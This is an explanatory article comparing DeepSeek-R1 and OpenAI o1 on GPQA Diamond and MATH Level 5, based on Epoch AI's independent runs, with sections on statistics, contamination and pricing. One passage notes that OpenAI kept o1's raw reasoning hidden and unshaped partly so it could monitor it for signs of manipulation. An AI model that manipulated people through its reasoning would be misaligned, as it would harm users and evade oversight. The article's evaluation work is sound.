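# Epoch AI's independent tests of DeepSeek-R1 against OpenAI o1 on GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5

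## What were the two models and the two tests, and why did an outside check matter?

In early 2025 the research institute Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on two tests it already used to compare models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 answered roughly 70% correctly, about four percentage points behind OpenAI's o1. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard school competition problems, R1 scored 93% and o1 95%. OpenAI charged about 27 times as much per token (a unit of text, often part of a word) for o1 as DeepSeek did for R1.

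The mathematics scores come from Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025)*, which also lists the January version of R1, and from Epoch AI's *o1*. The best models have since reached 97% on GPQA Diamond and 98% on MATH Level 5. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* called GPQA "clearly saturated", meaning that top models make too few errors for the test to distinguish between them.

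### The two models

R1 and o1 are reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters (the learned numbers that make up the model) and run it. By September 2025, people had downloaded it 10.9 million times from the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

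R1 has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that DeepSeek had released a month earlier. Epoch AI's newsletter describes it as a "mixture of experts" with 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are used for any one token. Most of the parameters are in sub-networks called experts. Each expert layer has 256 experts and selects eight of them for a given token, plus one more expert that processes every token.

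What R1 adds to V3 is reinforcement learning, a form of automated trial and error. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sets out the procedure. The model writes 16 attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check. A rule gives each attempt a reward for a correct final result (a number that matches the known answer, say, or code that passes a set of tests) and for keeping to the required format. The procedure then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

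advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, no attempt scores better than another, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

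DeepSeek first applied this to V3 without any worked examples. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, and its reasoning grew longer as training went on. But the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore began with thousands of readable examples and added a reward for staying in one language. It then trained the model on both reasoning and ordinary text, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that also covered helpfulness and safety.

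Both of Epoch AI's tests consist of questions with a single checkable answer, the kind DeepSeek had most directly trained R1 to answer. A model can do well on such questions and still be ordinary at other tasks. DeepSeek reported, for example, that R1-Zero was weak at writing and open-ended question answering.

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and the version in this comparison dates from 17 December. Like R1, it was trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that accuracy rises with more training and with more computation spent on each question. OpenAI keeps the weights closed. Customers send questions to its servers through an API (a paid connection between one program and another) and receive an answer with, at most, a summary of the reasoning. OpenAI said it wanted to monitor the raw chain of thought for signs of manipulation, for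 example, which meant not training the chain to follow company policy, and it did not want users to see a chain without that training. It also cited competitive advantage. An outside tester could therefore mark o1's final answers but could not read how the model reached them, whereas anyone who runs R1 can read everything it writes.

### GPQA Diamond

GPQA stands for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option questions and tried to make them hard for a clever outsider to answer, even with a search engine. To test this, other specialists in the field answered each question, and so did skilled people from outside it, who had unrestricted use of the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the outsiders scored 34%, while specialists who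 held or were pursuing a PhD in the subject scored 65%, or 74% after adjusting for errors identified in retrospect.

An expert score of 65% suggests that some of the questions were doubtful. The Diamond subset is meant to keep only the sound ones. It contains 198 questions that, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, the expert validators answered correctly and at most one of three non-experts did.

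The validators cannot have scored 65% on the Diamond set, because a question entered it only if they got it right. Even so, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, attaches the 65% and 34% to Diamond, as do many comparisons. A fair human baseline needs new experts. OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs, who scored just under 70%, according to a press report that Human Progress quotes. R1 scored about the same. OpenAI cautioned that beating PhDs on these questions does not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects, and the same applies to R1.

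Blind guessing earns 25% on average, so the useful range of scores starts there. A model that could solve 60% of the questions and guessed on the rest would score 70% on average. A model can score below 25% because Epoch AI gives no credit for answers in the wrong format; Yi-34B-Chat, an older Chinese model, scored only about 15%.

Here is an invented question in the style of the test:

> An inhibitor binds only to the enzyme-substrate complex. The inhibitor's concentration equals its dissociation constant, and the substrate concentration is one hundredth of the enzyme's Michaelis constant. How does the inhibitor change the initial rate of the reaction?
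>
> (A) It halves the rate. (B) It lowers the rate by about a third. (C) It lowers the rate by about 1%. (D) It doubles the rate.

The answer is C. At such a low substrate concentration, hardly any of the enzyme is in the enzyme-substrate complex, so the inhibitor has almost nothing to bind. A quick search would show that inhibitors of this type lower the maximum rate, here by half, which would point to A.

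### MATH, its hardest level, and MATH-500

The second test is older. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presented 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training models and 5,000 for testing them. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus. Each has a difficulty level from 1 to 5, following the ratings of Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. Within each subject, the problems people find easiest are level 1 and the hardest are level 5. The first problems of the AMC 8, a contest for younger pupils, are often level 1, while AIME problems are level 5.

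For a rough human comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the test problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 8 right. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 and missed the other two through arithmetic errors. Language models at the time scored between 3% and 6.9%. If the trend they saw had continued, a model would have needed about 10<sup>35</sup> parameters to reach 40%, so they concluded that progress would have to come from new algorithms. R1, which has fewer than 10<sup>12</sup> parameters, illustrates that they were right and that those algorithms came quickly.

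By September 2024, OpenAI was saying that the best models did too well on MATH for the test to separate them. Epoch AI addressed this by using only *MATH Level 5*, the 1,324 problems at the test set's highest difficulty level, about a quarter of the total. Models were not yet scoring near the maximum on these problems when Epoch AI chose them. In Epoch AI's runs, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at that time, solved 21% of them.

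An invented problem of this kind:

> How many integers from 1 to 2,025 leave remainder 2 when divided by 5 and remainder 3 when divided by 7, but are not multiples of 3?

The integers that meet the first two conditions are 17, 52, 87 and so on in steps of 35, 58 in all. Every third one, starting with 87, is a multiple of 3. Removing those 19 leaves 39, which is the answer. The problem isn't multiple choice, so a guess is very unlikely to be right.

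DeepSeek tested R1's math ability on MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from all five difficulty levels. Because the sample includes easy problems, the same model should score higher on it than on MATH Level 5. A gap between DeepSeek's math score and Epoch AI's is therefore expected and doesn't suggest that DeepSeek exaggerated. On GPQA Diamond, both used the same 198 questions, so their scores can be compared directly.

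### Epoch AI and the case for an outside run

Epoch AI says its mission is to inform the public about developments in AI. It says philanthropic grants and donations fund most of its testing, with dedicated grants and commissions for certain projects. On 27 November 2024 it opened its Benchmarking Hub, a public database of test results, with GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5 as the first two tests. It chose them partly because they were convenient to run, still hard enough to be informative, and familiar to researchers.

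Epoch AI said in its launch announcement (2024) that it started the project because people in the field often relied on AI companies' claims about their own models. Self-reported scores can mislead even when they are honest. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran the model 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take three points. It attributed the difference to test settings but could not say which ones, because developers often leave out the prompt they used and the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.

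The way a developer scores answers can affect the result as much as the prompt does. OpenAI reported that its earlier model GPT-4o scored 50.6% on GPQA Diamond with a single attempt at each question, and 56.1% when the most common answer from 64 attempts was counted. Both scores are valid, but comparing one company's single-attempt score with another's majority-vote score would be misleading.

An outside check also mattered because DeepSeek had chosen which results to report. When R1 came out, the main evidence that it matched o1 was a table in DeepSeek's own report, which compared the two models on 11 tests and showed o1 ahead on six. In its newsletter, Epoch AI took this as a sign that the two were close, but still expected o1 to be somewhat better overall, because companies tend to publish results that make their models look good. Epoch AI had settled on its two tests before R1 existed,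 so DeepSeek had no say in the choice.

Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (7 February 2025) announced that readers could look up the prompt, response and mark for each question, and used R1's run on GPQA Diamond as its example. An independent run still reflects only one set of choices, and Epoch AI warns that small changes to the prompt can sometimes move a score a good deal. However, it makes the same choices for every model.

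Even an impartial tester's results depend partly on chance. A test is a sample of the questions its writers might have asked, and a different sample would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much the score might vary for that reason. For a model that gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, it is roughly the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. A score of 72% on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, nearly as much as the gap between R1 and o1 on that test. A score of 93% on MATH Level 5's 1,324 questions has a standard error of only 0.7 points, so chance affects scores on that test much less.

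The other problem is contamination, meaning that the test questions, or close copies, may have been in a model's training data. A high score would then partly reflect memorization. Rerunning the test with new code doesn't fix this, because the questions are the same. Epoch AI considers the risk especially important for MATH Level 5, because many developers have trained their models on mathematical material that may overlap with it. The problems come from public contests, and many have been on the web for years.

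There is some direct evidence about memorisation on GPQA. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, confirmed V3's performance using a held-out set of GPQA questions in *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025). If V3 had merely memorised the published questions, its score should have dropped. This is reassuring about V3, from which DeepSeek made R1, but it doesn't show what R1 may have seen in its later training, and it has no bearing on the mathematics test.

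## What did Epoch AI measure, and did it confirm DeepSeek's figures?

On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI's results agree with DeepSeek's about as closely as a test of 198 questions allows. DeepSeek reported 71.5% for R1, while Epoch AI has published 71.7% and, on its current pages, 69%. In mathematics, Epoch AI used MATH Level 5, a harder set of problems than DeepSeek used, so its score of 93% neither confirms nor refutes DeepSeek's 97.3%.

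### How Epoch AI ran the tests

Epoch AI uses Inspect, an open-source program from the UK government that sends questions to a model, records the replies and marks them. It gives the model each question on its own, without worked examples (zero-shot prompting). It leaves the system prompt, where a developer can put standing instructions, empty and uses the hosting company's default temperature.

For GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI prompts the model to think step by step and finish with a line containing the word "Answer" and a letter. For MATH Level 5, it asks for a step-by-step solution and a last line in the same style with the result. A reply without that line scores zero, even if the working reaches the right answer.

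Mathematical answers are harder to mark than letters because the same number can be written in different ways, such as 5/2 or 2.5. Epoch AI has three methods for marking them. The first tidies the notation and compares the text of the model's answer with that of the correct one. The second uses algebra software to check whether the two are equal. The third uses a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to judge whether they match, and Epoch AI's charts normally use this method.

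Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and eight times on MATH Level 5, then averages the results. That makes 3,168 answers on the first test and 10,592 on the second. A model may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next, and repetition reduces the effect of this randomness on the score, but not the effect of which questions happen to be in the test.

On 7 February 2025, Epoch AI announced that it had rebuilt the system behind these runs. The overhaul made R1's GPQA Diamond answers public, with a bot check to keep the questions out of training data. The new system also links each run to the exact version of the code that produced it. Epoch AI published the code but warned that the public copies might differ slightly from what it ran.

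Epoch AI has not made the mathematics answers open in this way, citing "ongoing copyright discussions", so outsiders can't check whether R1 lost points over formatting. DeepSeek's training rewarded mathematical answers in a set format, such as inside a box, whereas Epoch AI's prompt requires an answer line and makes the box optional. If R1 left out that line on one problem in a hundred, it would lose up to a percentage point for reasons unrelated to mathematics.

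### How DeepSeek's tests differed

For GPQA Diamond, *DeepSeek-R1* reports using the prompt from simple-evals, OpenAI's public testing code. Epoch AI used a prompt with nearly the same wording in its earlier runs. Comparing the two GPQA scores is therefore a good way to check DeepSeek's reporting, but it doesn't show much about how R1 would do with a different prompt.

The sampling differed more. DeepSeek used a temperature of 0.6 and chose each token from the most likely candidates that together made up 95% of the probability. It collected 64 answers to each GPQA question and 16 to each MATH-500 problem, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. The reported score is the average over all the answers, not the result of a majority vote. DeepSeek avoided a temperature of zero, at which a model always picks the most likely token, because it found that setting made long answers more repetitive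 and scores less stable.

DeepSeek took o1's scores on GPQA Diamond and MATH-500 from official reports instead of running the model itself, because it found OpenAI's API hard to reach from mainland China. DeepSeek's table therefore compares its own measurement of R1 with OpenAI's measurement of o1, whereas Epoch AI tested both models itself.

| Test | Source of the scores | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
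| GPQA Diamond | Epoch AI, comparison with self-reported scores | 71.7% (standard error 3.2) | not included |
| GPQA Diamond | Epoch AI, current model pages | 69% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond | DeepSeek's paper | 71.5% | 75.7% (official report) |
| MATH Level 5 | Epoch AI, current model pages | 93% | 95% |
| MATH-500 | DeepSeek's paper | 97.3% | 96.4% (official report) |

o1's scores could depend on its reasoning effort, a setting users can choose that influences how long it works before answering. Epoch AI's *o1 (high)* describes an evaluation at high effort. It lists the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined scale of model ability, as the Epoch AI page that gives o1 77% and 95%. That page doesn't state the setting, but its two results probably also come from high effort.

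### Why Epoch AI has two GPQA scores for R1

Epoch AI does not explain the difference between 71.7% and 69%. Neither score comes with a date, a host or a number of passes.

R1's score of 71.7% very probably comes from a single pass through the questions, not the usual 16. It equals 142 right answers out of 198, which a single pass could produce, but this is weak evidence because about one in five scores with one decimal place would match a whole number of questions by luck. The standard error is stronger evidence, because Epoch AI's comparison lists it as 3.2 points, exactly what the formula in the previous section gives for a single pass. Averaging over many passes normally makes the standard error smaller, because a question that the model gets right half the time then counts as a half instead of as 0 or 1. In the same comparison, Qwen 3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored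 70.7% with a standard error of 2.7 points, where a single pass would have given 3.2.

The 69% may then come from a separate run with more passes. If R1's answers vary from pass to pass as much as Qwen 3's appear to, the score from one pass would typically be within about 1.8 points of the average over many passes. A difference of 2.7 points would be a little unusual but not surprising.

The choice of host is another possible cause. Many companies host open-weight models, and Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that this choice was the largest source of variation in scores. Some hosts cut replies short or returned empty ones. The article also reports that Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and got average GPQA Diamond scores from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs with the same set-up varied about as much.

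Epoch AI's scores for other models have also changed. It listed the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 58% before the overhaul and 55% later. The evidence doesn't establish whether R1's score changed because of chance, the host or something else. Epoch AI's downloadable results may provide at least part of the answer because they include a start date for each run, as LLM Reference's *GPQA* shows for newer models.

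### Epoch AI's test of DeepSeek's claim

The 71.7% figure comes from a study in which Epoch AI compared its own GPQA Diamond results with published scores for eight models, one from each developer. It used a z-test, which divides the gap between two scores by the standard error:

z = (71.5 − 71.7) ÷ 3.2 = −0.06

The corresponding p-value is 0.95, meaning that if chance alone separated the two scores, a gap at least this large would occur 95% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that DeepSeek's score is accurate.

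The test would also have missed a fairly large exaggeration. Epoch AI treats a gap as significant when p is below 0.05, which here means a gap of more than 1.96 × 3.2, or about 6.3 points. Any claim between 65.4% and 78.0% would have passed. If DeepSeek had claimed 77%, level with o1, the result would have been z = 1.66 and p = 0.10.

DeepSeek's claim also passes a stricter test. Most of the 3.2-point standard error comes from which questions happen to be in the benchmark, but DeepSeek and Epoch AI used the same questions. That leaves the randomness in the model's sampling, about 1.8 points for a single pass if Qwen 3 is a fair guide. A gap of more than about 3.6 points would then be suspicious, and the gap between their scores is well below that.

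The 2.5-point gap from the 69% score is harder to explain. If that score is an average over 16 passes, sampling luck should account for only about half a point. A difference in host or settings could explain the rest, so the gap isn't evidence of exaggeration.

None of the eight models in the study had a significant gap. There was still a slight lean in the developers' favour. Six of the seven scores that developers reported themselves were higher than Epoch AI's, by between 0.4 points for Qwen 3 and 2.8 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. DeepSeek's was the only one that was lower. (For the eighth model, Mistral Large 2, Epoch AI used another tester's score that the developer had endorsed.)

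The study covered only one model per developer, so it left out the ten-point gap between Anthropic's and Epoch AI's scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same z-test on that gap gives z = 3.3 (p < 0.001). Because outside runs can differ this much from a developer's, the close match for R1 is more informative.

### Was o1 really ahead?

o1 scored higher than R1 on both of Epoch AI's tests. Epoch AI's comparison in early 2025 put the gap on GPQA Diamond at about four points. On its current pages the gap is eight points, and with the 71.7% figure for R1 it would be about five.

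On GPQA Diamond, o1 scored 77%, with a standard error of about 3.0 points, and R1 scored 69%, with a standard error of about 3.3. The standard error of the gap between them is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or about 4.4 points. The 8-point gap is therefore 1.8 standard errors (p = 0.07). If R1's score is taken as 71.7%, the gap shrinks to 1.2 standard errors (p = 0.23). Neither gap is significant at the usual 5% level, so chance could explain either one.

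The MATH Level 5 gap is smaller, but the test has far more questions. The standard error is about 0.7 points for R1 and 0.6 for o1, which makes it about 0.9 for the gap. Dividing the two-point gap by 0.9 gives a z of about 2.2 and a p-value of 0.03, which is just significant. But Epoch AI's pages round scores to whole percentages, so the unrounded gap could be between one point (z = 1.1) and three (z = 3.3).

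Both models answered the same questions, but these calculations treat their scores as if they came from different tests. A question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, and comparing the models question by question removes this shared difficulty. This comparison counts only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

An eight-point gap on GPQA Diamond is about 16 questions. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, exactly one model would be right on about 79 questions, and dividing 16 by the square root of 79 gives the same z of 1.8 as before. If there were only 36 such questions, with o1 right on 26 and R1 right on 10, z would be 16 ÷ √36, or 2.7, and p would be 0.008. The evidence for o1's lead would then be much stronger, even with the same overall scores. Epoch AI's public logs allow this question-by-question comparison for GPQA Diamond,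 but not for MATH Level 5.

DeepSeek's table marks o1's lead on GPQA Diamond, 75.7% to 71.5%, as statistically significant at the 1% level. That is hard to justify from two averages over 198 questions, because a test that treats the two scores as independent gives a z of about 0.9. The gap would be significant if each of R1's 64 answers per question counted as independent evidence, but *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't show the calculation.

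### What the mathematics scores can show

R1 leads o1 on MATH-500 in DeepSeek's table, while o1 leads R1 on MATH Level 5 in Epoch AI's results. The two findings are compatible. R1's lead on MATH-500 is 0.9 points, or between four and five problems out of 500. The standard error of that gap is about 1.1 points, so it could easily be chance. The two models' MATH-500 scores also came from different testers.

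R1's scores of 97.3% on MATH-500 and 93% on MATH Level 5 are also compatible. If MATH-500 has the same share of level 5 problems as the full test set, it has about 132 of them, and a model that scored 93% on those would miss about nine. R1 missed between 13 and 14 of the 500 problems, so it would have missed four or five of the other 368, for a high but believable score of almost 99% on the easier levels. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a similar pattern for R1-Zero, which scored about 90% on level 5 problems and 95.9% on MATH-500 as a whole.

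Another outside tester, Artificial Analysis, did use DeepSeek's problem set, MATH-500. Dataconomy's *DeepSeek R1 (Jan ’25)* reproduces its results, which put R1 at 96.6%, within a point of DeepSeek's figure. The page also gives R1 70.8% on GPQA, misprinted as 708%. Agreement was much weaker on the AIME, where Artificial Analysis measured R1 at 68.3% on what appears to be the 2024 paper and DeepSeek reported 79.8%. DeepSeek's GPQA and MATH-500 scores, the two that Epoch AI's tests bear on, have held up better than its AIME score.

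### Could R1 have seen the questions before?

Agreement between DeepSeek and Epoch AI doesn't rule out contamination, which Epoch AI considers a particular risk for MATH Level 5. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a filter meant to prevent contamination, which removed any training text that shared ten consecutive words or similar units with a test question or solution. The filter removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. For the later stages of training, DeepSeek drew its mathematics problems only from competitions held before 2023 and filtered those too. But this kind of filter misses reworded questions, and DeepSeek acknowledges that tests released before 2024, which include both of Epoch AI's, may be contaminated.

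METR checked whether DeepSeek-V3 had memorised answers by testing it on the original GPQA Diamond questions, versions that o1 had paraphrased, and 18 questions that GPQA's creators had never published. V3 scored about the same on the paraphrased questions as on the originals, and around 10% better on the unpublished ones. The other models METR tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed the same pattern, so the unpublished questions were probably a little easier. Eighteen questions are too few to prove much, because a score of 60% would have a standard error of more than 11 percentage points. The paraphrased set is better evidence because it is 11 times as large, although a model might still recognise a reworded question.

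The result applies only to the base model that V3 and R1 share, not to R1's later training. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes two evaluations of R1 itself, but both concern its ability to act autonomously.

The best check of whether R1 can solve unfamiliar math problems is a contest held after its training. In DeepSeek's test, R1 solved 75% of the problems on the 2025 AIME, compared with 79.8% on the 2024 contest, a drop of less than one problem on a 15-problem paper. o1 solved 80%. Artificial Analysis's scores for R1 were lower but almost the same on both contests, at 68.3% and 68%. R1 could evidently solve hard problems it had not seen, but familiar problems could still account for a few points of its 93% on MATH Level 5, which is about the size of the gap between R1 and o1.

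## How much cheaper was R1, and why?

Per token, o1 cost about 27 times as much as R1. The gap was slightly smaller on Epoch AI's two tests, where o1's answers would have cost 23 or 24 times as much, because R1's answers were somewhat longer. But on 31 January 2025, eleven days after R1 came out, OpenAI released a smaller model that matched o1 on both tests at no more than about twice R1's cost.

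### The launch prices

Companies that sell models through an API charge separately for input, the text a customer sends, and output, the text the model writes. At launch, DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1, according to Vals AI, about 27 times as much for each. For input that the company had already processed and stored, DeepSeek charged $0.14 and OpenAI charged $7.50, about 54 times as much.

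Output makes up nearly all of the cost of running tests like Epoch AI's. A reasoning model's chain of thought counts as output, and OpenAI charges for o1's even though customers can't read it.

The newsletter Understanding AI reported that people could use R1 free on DeepSeek's website, while access to o1-pro, a stronger version of o1, cost $200. The newsletter's reviewer thought o1-pro was the better model.

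On 31 January, Ege Erdil wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that R1 was roughly on par with o1 and about 30 times cheaper, and that at those prices it was "simply a superior model". He based the claim of parity on DeepSeek's own table of 11 tests, not on Epoch AI's runs. Erdil expected o1 to be somewhat better overall, which is consistent with its lead on both of Epoch AI's tests.

### Cost per answer

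Price per token is not cost per answer, because one model may write much more than another to answer the same question. The output cost of a test is:

cost = number of questions × average tokens per answer × price per token

Epoch AI has published the average length of each model's answers. The table below combines those lengths with launch prices to give the cost of one pass through each test. It includes o3-mini, the smaller model that OpenAI released on 31 January.

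| Test | Model | Score | Tokens per answer | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | R1 | 72% | 7,595 | $3.29 |
| GPQA Diamond | o1 (high effort) | 77% | 6,358 | $75.53 |
| GPQA Diamond | o3-mini (high effort) | 77% | 7,718 | $6.72 |
| MATH Level 5 | R1 | 93% | 4,793 | $13.90 |
| MATH Level 5 | o1 (high effort) | 95% | 4,133 | $328.33 |
| MATH Level 5 | o3-mini (high effort) | 96% | 2,956 | $17.22 |

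These costs are calculations, not Epoch AI's actual bills, and they exclude the cost of input tokens. If each GPQA prompt were 300 tokens long, input would add about 90 cents for o1 and 3 cents for R1. According to Epoch AI's data, o1's scores of 77% and 95% come from its high-effort setting. At a lower setting, o1 would probably have cost less and might have scored lower.

R1's answers were 19% longer than o1's on GPQA Diamond and 16% longer on MATH Level 5. Even if its answers had been twice as long as o1's, R1 would still have been about 14 times cheaper.

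Each right answer on GPQA Diamond cost about 2.3 cents with R1 and 50 cents with o1. o1 got about ten more questions right and cost $72 more, or roughly $7 for each extra right answer. That could be worth paying where mistakes are expensive, but it is a high price for most uses.

R1's lower price also makes it cheaper to test. With Epoch AI's usual 16 passes on GPQA Diamond and eight on MATH Level 5, output would cost about $3,800 for o1 and $160 for R1. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* warns that as testing gets more expensive, fewer labs are likely to check developers' results.

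The ratio varies between tests. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) gives costs for ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles meant to be unlike anything in a model's training data. R1 cost $0.06 per puzzle and scored 15.8%. o1 cost from $0.43 at low effort, where it scored 20.5%, to $1.31 at high effort, where it scored 35%. o1 was therefore 7 to 22 times as expensive, although it was more accurate at every setting. R1's cost works out at around $10 per million tokens, well above DeepSeek's price, so ARC Prize probably ran it on another company's servers.

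R1 was not especially efficient with tokens. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen et al., 2025) compared nine models on eight kinds of reasoning task and found that o1 most often gave the best balance of accuracy and token use. On the 2025 AIME, R1 used at least five times as many tokens as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though their accuracy was within three percentage points. Token use also varied a lot when a model answered the same question several times, even if every answer was right, so customers can't know in advance what a single answer will cost.

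Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found a similar weakness in later open-weight models, which typically used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed models, and up to ten times as many on trivial questions such as the capital of Australia. This sometimes made them more expensive per question despite their lower prices per token. On one competition problem, the May 2025 version of R1 used an average of 3,104 reasoning tokens, compared with 268 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b.

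Some testers now publish the cost per task alongside the score. In 2026 the software developer Simon Willison described an Artificial Analysis chart in which DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model newer than R1, cost about $0.028 per task. The models that scored higher cost between $0.40 and $3 per task.

### Why o1 cost so much more

Erdil thought the main reason for the price gap was that OpenAI charged far more for o1 than it cost to run, while DeepSeek charged only a little more than R1's running cost. Erdil inferred this without cost figures from either company. Erdil also thought R1's reasoning might be shorter than o1's, but Epoch AI's token counts show it was longer on both tests.

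V3 and R1 have the same architecture, so V3's price is a partial check on DeepSeek's margin for R1. DeepSeek normally charged $1.10 per million output tokens for V3, half its price for R1. The difference may be justified because reasoning models write longer answers, and each new token takes more computation as the preceding text grows. Erdil calculates that with about 4,000 tokens of preceding text, processing that text takes roughly as much computation as the rest of the model's work, which doubles the computation per token.

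At the time, however, DeepSeek was selling V3 at a discount, for about $0.30. If that price covered its costs, its margin on R1 was not thin. But the price may have been below cost. AI News' *o3-mini launches, OpenAI on "wrong side of history"* (2025) relayed a claim that DeepSeek might be planning to subsidise its prices by 50% to gain market share.

R1's mixture-of-experts design also keeps its running costs down, because the model uses only about one in eighteen of its parameters for each token. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* explains that such a model runs faster and uses less energy than one of similar size that uses all its parameters for every token. DeepSeek also compresses the model's working record of earlier text, which reduces the memory needed for long answers. Erdil doubted that R1 was inherently more efficient than o1 but could not rule it out. Outsiders can't settle the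 question because OpenAI has not published o1's size or design.

Open weights may also hold prices down. Any company with the hardware can sell access to R1, whereas OpenAI controls who can sell access to o1. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore expect companies to sell open-weight models for little more than the computing costs. But competition doesn't explain why DeepSeek's own price was so low, because other hosts charged more. In January 2026, LLM Stats listed R1 at $7 per million input or output tokens from Together and $8 from Fireworks.

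Those prices split the 27-fold difference into two parts, though only roughly, because they are a year apart. Together charged about three times DeepSeek's launch price for output from the same model, so that part must come from how efficiently each company runs R1 or how much profit it takes. o1 cost about nine times what Together charged for R1, which could reflect OpenAI's margin, o1's design or both.

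The choice of host therefore affects how much a customer saves. METR estimated that R1 was between 5 and 28 times cheaper than the older leading models it considered comparable, depending on the host. The saving is much smaller for work with long inputs and short answers, because o1's input price was only about twice Together's. METR also had to exclude around 3% of its runs, which timed out because the outside host it used had unstable servers.

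The general fall in AI prices explains little of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of reaching a given score on tests such as GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of five to ten per year. At that rate, prices would have fallen by only 14% to 19% in the 34 days between the releases of the December version of o1 and R1.

### What R1 cost to train

News coverage often confused R1's low price with the low cost of training it. Training is a one-off expense. The cost of running a model depends on the computation it needs for each token, which for R1 would be the same even if its training had cost ten times as much.

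Most of the training cost went into the base model, V3. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, and that each trillion tokens took 3.7 days. Erdil worked out the cost from those figures:

14.8 trillion tokens × 180,000 chip-hours per trillion × $2 per chip-hour ≈ $5.3 million

Some commentators suspected DeepSeek of understating its costs. Erdil found this suspicion implausible and thought the reported cost was, if anything, high for a model of this design. Erdil estimated that DeepSeek used only about 23% of its chips' theoretical capacity, because the chips spent so much time exchanging data.

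Erdil estimated that the further training that turned V3 into R1 cost about $1 million. DeepSeek had not yet published all the details, so he assumed from its earlier work that each training step used 1,024 questions with 64 attempts at each. With about 8,000 steps and 4,000 tokens per attempt, the model would have generated about two trillion tokens.

The estimate turned out to be too high. DeepSeek's peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, put the cost of the further training at $294,000, as Scientific American reported. Erdil's assumption of 64 attempts per question was certainly wrong. *DeepSeek-R1* gives 16, and correcting this alone would cut the estimate to a quarter. Scientific American's subheading gives $300,000 as the cost of making R1, but this leaves out the roughly $6 million spent on the base model, which is about 95% of the total.

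The $6.3 million covers only the computing time for training. Erdil's figures exclude experiments, salaries and overheads. AI News reported an outside estimate that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips, had invested $1.3 billion in servers and had operating costs of $715 million. This is consistent with the $6 million figure, because a company can use the same servers for many experiments and models, and to serve customers.

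### OpenAI's cheaper model

The price comparison in Erdil's newsletter began to go out of date on the day it was published, 31 January, when OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model specialised in science, mathematics and coding. O3-mini cost $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, according to TechTalks' *What to know about OpenAI o3-mini* (2025). This was 93% less than o1 and twice as much as R1.

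OpenAI (2025) reported that o3-mini scored 77.0% on GPQA Diamond at high effort, and Epoch AI also measured 77%, the same as o1. On MATH Level 5, Epoch AI measured 96%, one point above o1. o3-mini wrote 38% less than R1 on MATH Level 5, which offset most of its higher price. Running that test cost only 24% more with o3-mini than with R1, while running GPQA Diamond cost twice as much. At the prices LLM Stats lists for Together and Fireworks, R1 would have cost more than o3-mini on both tests.

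OpenAI previewed o3-mini in December 2024, before DeepSeek released R1, so the model itself was not a response to DeepSeek, but its price may have been. AI News described a 63% price cut across OpenAI's small reasoning models as a reaction to R1, although OpenAI's announcement did not mention DeepSeek.

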